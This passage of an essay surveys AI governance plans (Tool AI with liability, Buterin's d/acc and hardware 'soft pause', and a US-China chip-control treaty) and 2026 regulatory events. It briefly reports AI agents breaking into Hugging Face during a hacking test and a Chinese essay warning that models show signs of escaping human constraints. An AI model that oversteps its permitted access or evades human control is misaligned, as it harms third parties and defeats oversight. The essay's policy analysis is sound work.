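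In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, Aguirre asks that people make the important decisions themselves and that any autonomy the system has come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. In early 2025 programmers could prove such things only about short programs. AI has since become very good at writing computer-checked proofs, which helps this part of the plan, but nobody knows how to state "stays under human control" as a theorem about a large neural network.

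Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that the delay is worth it because people can still build AGI later but can't undo a disaster. Many jobs would disappear anyway, since people with good tools need fewer colleagues. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) separates tools that replace expertise, such as dishwashers and cash machines, from tools that work with an expert. The same technology can often take either form. The article's example is an AI designed to replace part of radiologists' work, when its makers could have built one to work with radiologists.

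Sales of tools would pay for most of this. Aguirre wants governments to pay for what markets neglect, through an "Apollo project" covering security features on chips, methods of proof, secure software and AI for science.

Tools then have to compete with agents that work alone. Suppose a person's check costs *H* and lowers the chance of a harmful mistake from *q* to *p*. If a mistake does damage *D*, and the company using the AI pays a share *s* of the damage, the check is worth its cost when

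*s* × (*q* − *p*) × *D* > *H*.

In an invented example, a human check costs $80 and lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2%. A company that pays for all the damage should then keep the human checker if a mistake would cause more than $1,000 in damage. If the company pays for only a tenth of the damage, the threshold is $10,000, which shows why supporters of Tool AI care so much about liability. When agents improve tenfold, so that the check lowers the chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.2%, both thresholds rise tenfold. Liability therefore protects less human work as agents become more reliable.

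Aguirre's 2026 essays, *A Better Path for AI*, rely on this incentive. Donline (2026), a blog that reposted the May announcement, lists controls on compute, oversight that grows with a system's capability, and a framework that ties responsibility to autonomy. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre adds limits on access and guardrails outside the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests how regulators might tell tools from agents. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and proposes "autonomy certificates" based on tests of how an agent works with its user.

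Limits on compute would have to be international, because a ban in one country mostly moves the technology elsewhere, as Keep The Future Human acknowledges. Regulators would also have to lower the limits constantly, because better software keeps reducing the compute a given model needs. At the rate Chan and colleagues estimate, the limits would have to fall by roughly 84% a year just to keep the same model out of reach.

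The most serious objection to Tool AI is that a customer can turn a tool into an agent with a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it and carries out whatever it proposes. Holding whoever wrote the program liable answers this objection for a hospital or a bank. It is a much weaker answer for an AI company that uses its own best model to do research, because there is no customer, no product to certify, and a possible gain far larger than any damages the company could pay. An intelligence explosion would start inside such a company, so Tool AI would need rules for work done inside laboratories.

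Many supporters don't want Tool AI to last forever. The Foresight scenario says that nearly every expert interviewed for it preferred Tool AI "at least for the near term". In comments on the launch, the Foresight Institute's team said that people mostly saw it as an interim arrangement that would give society time to prepare for AGI. One reader of the launch had run a survey on an effective altruism forum, where one person out of 39 voted to ban AI agents. The sample is tiny and the group unusual, but the result suggests that even people who worry about AI hesitate to support the ban that Tool AI might require.

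### Decentralized defense

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, coined the name d/acc for decentralized, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. Air filters slow the disease everywhere, cheap testers detect it on a person's breath, and any modern clinic can make the vaccine from public instructions. About 60% of people wear masks or stay home when their tester tells them to, and the disease dies out. The arithmetic is plausible, because if those 60% infected nobody, the disease would keep spreading only if each patient would otherwise have infected more than 2.5 people.

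Buterin defends combining decentralization, defense and faster progress by considering what happens when each is missing. He argues that decentralized technology with no preference for defense risks a catastrophe, or a protector who takes power and keeps it. Defense under central control fails when whoever controls it is the danger. Defense without faster progress loses to anyone who secretly cheats and moves ahead.

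Paying for all this is hard because companies usually earn money by controlling something other people need, and d/acc tries to remove such points of control. Buterin therefore wants new ways to fund public goods. One is quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)²

Under the formula, a hundred people who give $1 each raise $10,000 for a project, nearly all of it from a matching fund, while one person who gives $100 raises $100. In practice the fund is limited, so it scales down every match. Because the formula rewards broad support, it has tended to become a popularity contest, and little-known software that everything else depends on gets nothing.

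Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people answer big questions badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models estimate the rest of the answers, and the scheme gives most weight to the models that agree with the jurors. None of these schemes handles money on a scale close to that of AI, where four companies plan to spend more than $720 billion this year. Buterin also concedes that the leading projects in most areas of d/acc are still proprietary.

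Nobody has to give up autonomous AI for d/acc to work, since defenders can use the same systems as attackers, but defense has to keep up with offense. One bad sign is Epoch AI's finding that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks before users had installed them. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* considers a world that favors attackers. If people there could prove to one another that what they build is purely defensive, they could make up for its higher cost by building a great deal of it without frightening their neighbors. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) objects that decentralized use often hides centralized production, as when households own solar panels that only large organizations can make. The same is true of AI chips, so d/acc would reduce dependence on large companies without ending it.

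Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules as a means of enforcement, because detailed rules soon go out of date. For example, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. Under Buterin's proposal, users would be liable first, then the companies that provide or develop the AI. He would also hold owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do serious harm, which would give every laboratory and data center a reason to improve its security. Liability would not reach armies, which Buterin thinks are the most likely source of a catastrophe.

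The objection Buterin found most compelling is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't enough time to build these defenses, so people must also slow the dangerous technology down. He responds by proposing a "soft pause", which would make it possible to cut the world's compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a security chip that stops the machine unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign a permission every week. Each signature would work for every machine or for none, so no government could exempt its own machines.

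With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, such a cut would erase one to two years of growth and shrink OpenAI's hypothetical workforce of 20 million AI researchers to between 200,000 and two million. But existing machines lack the chip, so installation would have to start well before the emergency. If every new machine had one from now on and the world's compute kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, about 89% of compute would be covered after two years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, reaching 90% would take nearly six years, not counting old machines wearing out.

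Even then, the pause would be temporary, because by Buterin's rule of thumb a laptop can do what a supercomputer did five years earlier. Buterin also discussed an older worry with 80,000 Hours, that a sudden discovery could let whoever makes it find every further improvement before anyone else. Defenses that many people build gradually would be of little use against that. So d/acc is a good plan for a slow transition, but it needs an international agreement about chips to work in a fast one.

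### An agreed limit on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement is a single sentence and doesn't explain how a ban would work, but later proposals do. Some campaigners want governments to build an "off switch" for AI development and then use it to impose a long halt. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposal, which it calls Plan A, is more permissive.

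Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. The two countries would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers. Each would send auditors to the other's sites, with monitoring equipment that the plan's supporters think engineers could finish in one or two years. The two governments would then jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would spend years in guarded data centers working out how to make a superintelligence safe.

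Investors would lose less than under a complete halt, because companies could keep training and selling AI below the ceiling. Plan A predicts that these systems would make economies grow so fast that governments could pay every citizen a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. This is speculative, but if AI turned out to be far less productive, the danger that justifies the treaty would probably be smaller too. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, makes a similar argument.

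A country that keeps the agreement is safe only if its rival can't cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that the rest would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. By Epoch AI's estimate of the world's compute, the missing 1.5% would have equaled about 240,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, they could repeat the estimated training run of Grok 4 in about two months. One country's hidden share would be smaller, and scattered chips work together poorly. The estimate of more than a decade also depends on how quickly a secret team could improve its software, which is about as uncertain as the returns to research.

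Agreements between rivals often fail. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect. Plan A sensibly calls for finishing the safety research quickly, within a decade or two, before the agreement breaks down or a dangerous AI can run on university hardware.

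The plan does nothing to solve the problem of getting started. It assumes that American leaders choose wisely, while everyone else behaves realistically. It predicts that China would accept because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but the United States would be giving up a lead. An American government that expects to win the race has little reason to sign unless it also fears the consequences of winning. Alexander hopes that a crisis will create that fear and that a finished plan will then be ready. Buterin's objection to Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win first and then impose limits on China also applies here. Any regime that counts everyone's chips gives great power to whoever does the counting. Joint control by two governments is better than control by one, but power would still be very concentrated.

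Tool AI needs international limits on compute, d/acc needs weekly signatures if AI advances quickly, and Plan A needs inspectors. If AI advances quickly, all three therefore depend on the United States and China agreeing about hardware. In August 2025, *Forecasting AI Futures*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, put the chance that both countries would be parties to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system around November 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2036. These forecasts suggest that general AI is more likely to arrive before such a treaty than after it. However, the treaty forecast is more than a year old, and AI policy has changed a good deal since.

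### What governments and publics did in 2026

The European Union's ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on December 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment to the AI Act that introduced this ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, until December 2027 and August 2028. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, but it does not limit how capable a model may become.

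In the United States, courts have become more important than legislatures. According to Tech Policy Press, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for young users. If the states win, companies will probably change their chatbots and keep training larger models.

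California's suit of November 16, by contrast, concerns harm from a developer's tests of its own systems, before any customer was involved. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. California argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and had inadequate safeguards. A ruling against OpenAI would make developers liable for some of what happens inside their laboratories, which Tool AI's plan for liability leaves out. The ruling would still cost OpenAI little compared with what it spends on compute, unless the court also ordered it to change its methods.

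China has moved toward regulation, though so far mostly in words. On November 3 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems' whole life cycle, which could include training. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes Plan A's assumption about Chinese fears more believable. But a country that is behind might also publish such an essay to get its rival to slow down, so inspections would be better evidence of those fears.

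Governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on November 21 to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write a text and that whether it will be binding is undecided. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resists binding rules. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin work by October 2027. Even a strong treaty would limit only military uses of AI. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in the two years the experts have to write the text.

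Laws lag well behind public concern about the pace of AI. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. They may want quite different things, from slower research to fewer chatbots in schools, so the finding doesn't make clear which law a politician should pass. So far voters have acted on this concern mainly by restricting data centers, which slows the growth of compute a little but doesn't limit what developers do with it.

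In 2026, the uses of AI changed much more than the course of frontier development. California's suit and China's planned standards could affect development, but neither has yet stopped a developer from training anything. Regulation also moved in both directions, as Europe delayed its broadest rules while American states began to sue.

### Events that would show a change of course

The clearest sign of progress would be an exchange of information about chips. If the United States and China told each other where their largest AI data centers were, and each let the other's inspectors into even one, they would have begun to put into practice an agreement that now exists only in essays. A joint declaration without inspections would mean much less. Chipmakers could also begin fitting machines with a security chip like the one Buterin describes. The chip would restrict nobody at first, but each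 year without it adds to the stock of hardware that no one can pause. If Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of a treaty from 16% to above 50%, they would probably be reacting to steps like these.

For Tool AI, the figure to watch is the share of research that AI does with only high-level human supervision, which had reached 26% at Anthropic by August. Autonomy would be limited in practice if a court ruling, an insurer's terms or a regulator's certificate led a leading developer to hold that share down while its models kept improving. If the share kept rising while the developer sold carefully supervised tools to hospitals, Tool AI would have changed the developer's products but not how it does research.

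d/acc needs defenders to get faster, which Epoch AI could test by repeating its Firefox experiment with newer models. If users received security fixes before an AI could turn them into attacks, and public funds had paid for the improvement, defensive technology would be keeping pace with frontier AI. If attacks still came first, as they did with GLM-5.3, d/acc would also need the pause.

In Europe, the first postponed duties are due to begin on December 2, 2027. If they start on time, that would show that legislators can hold to a rule that companies dislike. A legal limit on the capability of new models, in any country that has a frontier developer, would be a far bigger change, and no government has yet adopted one.
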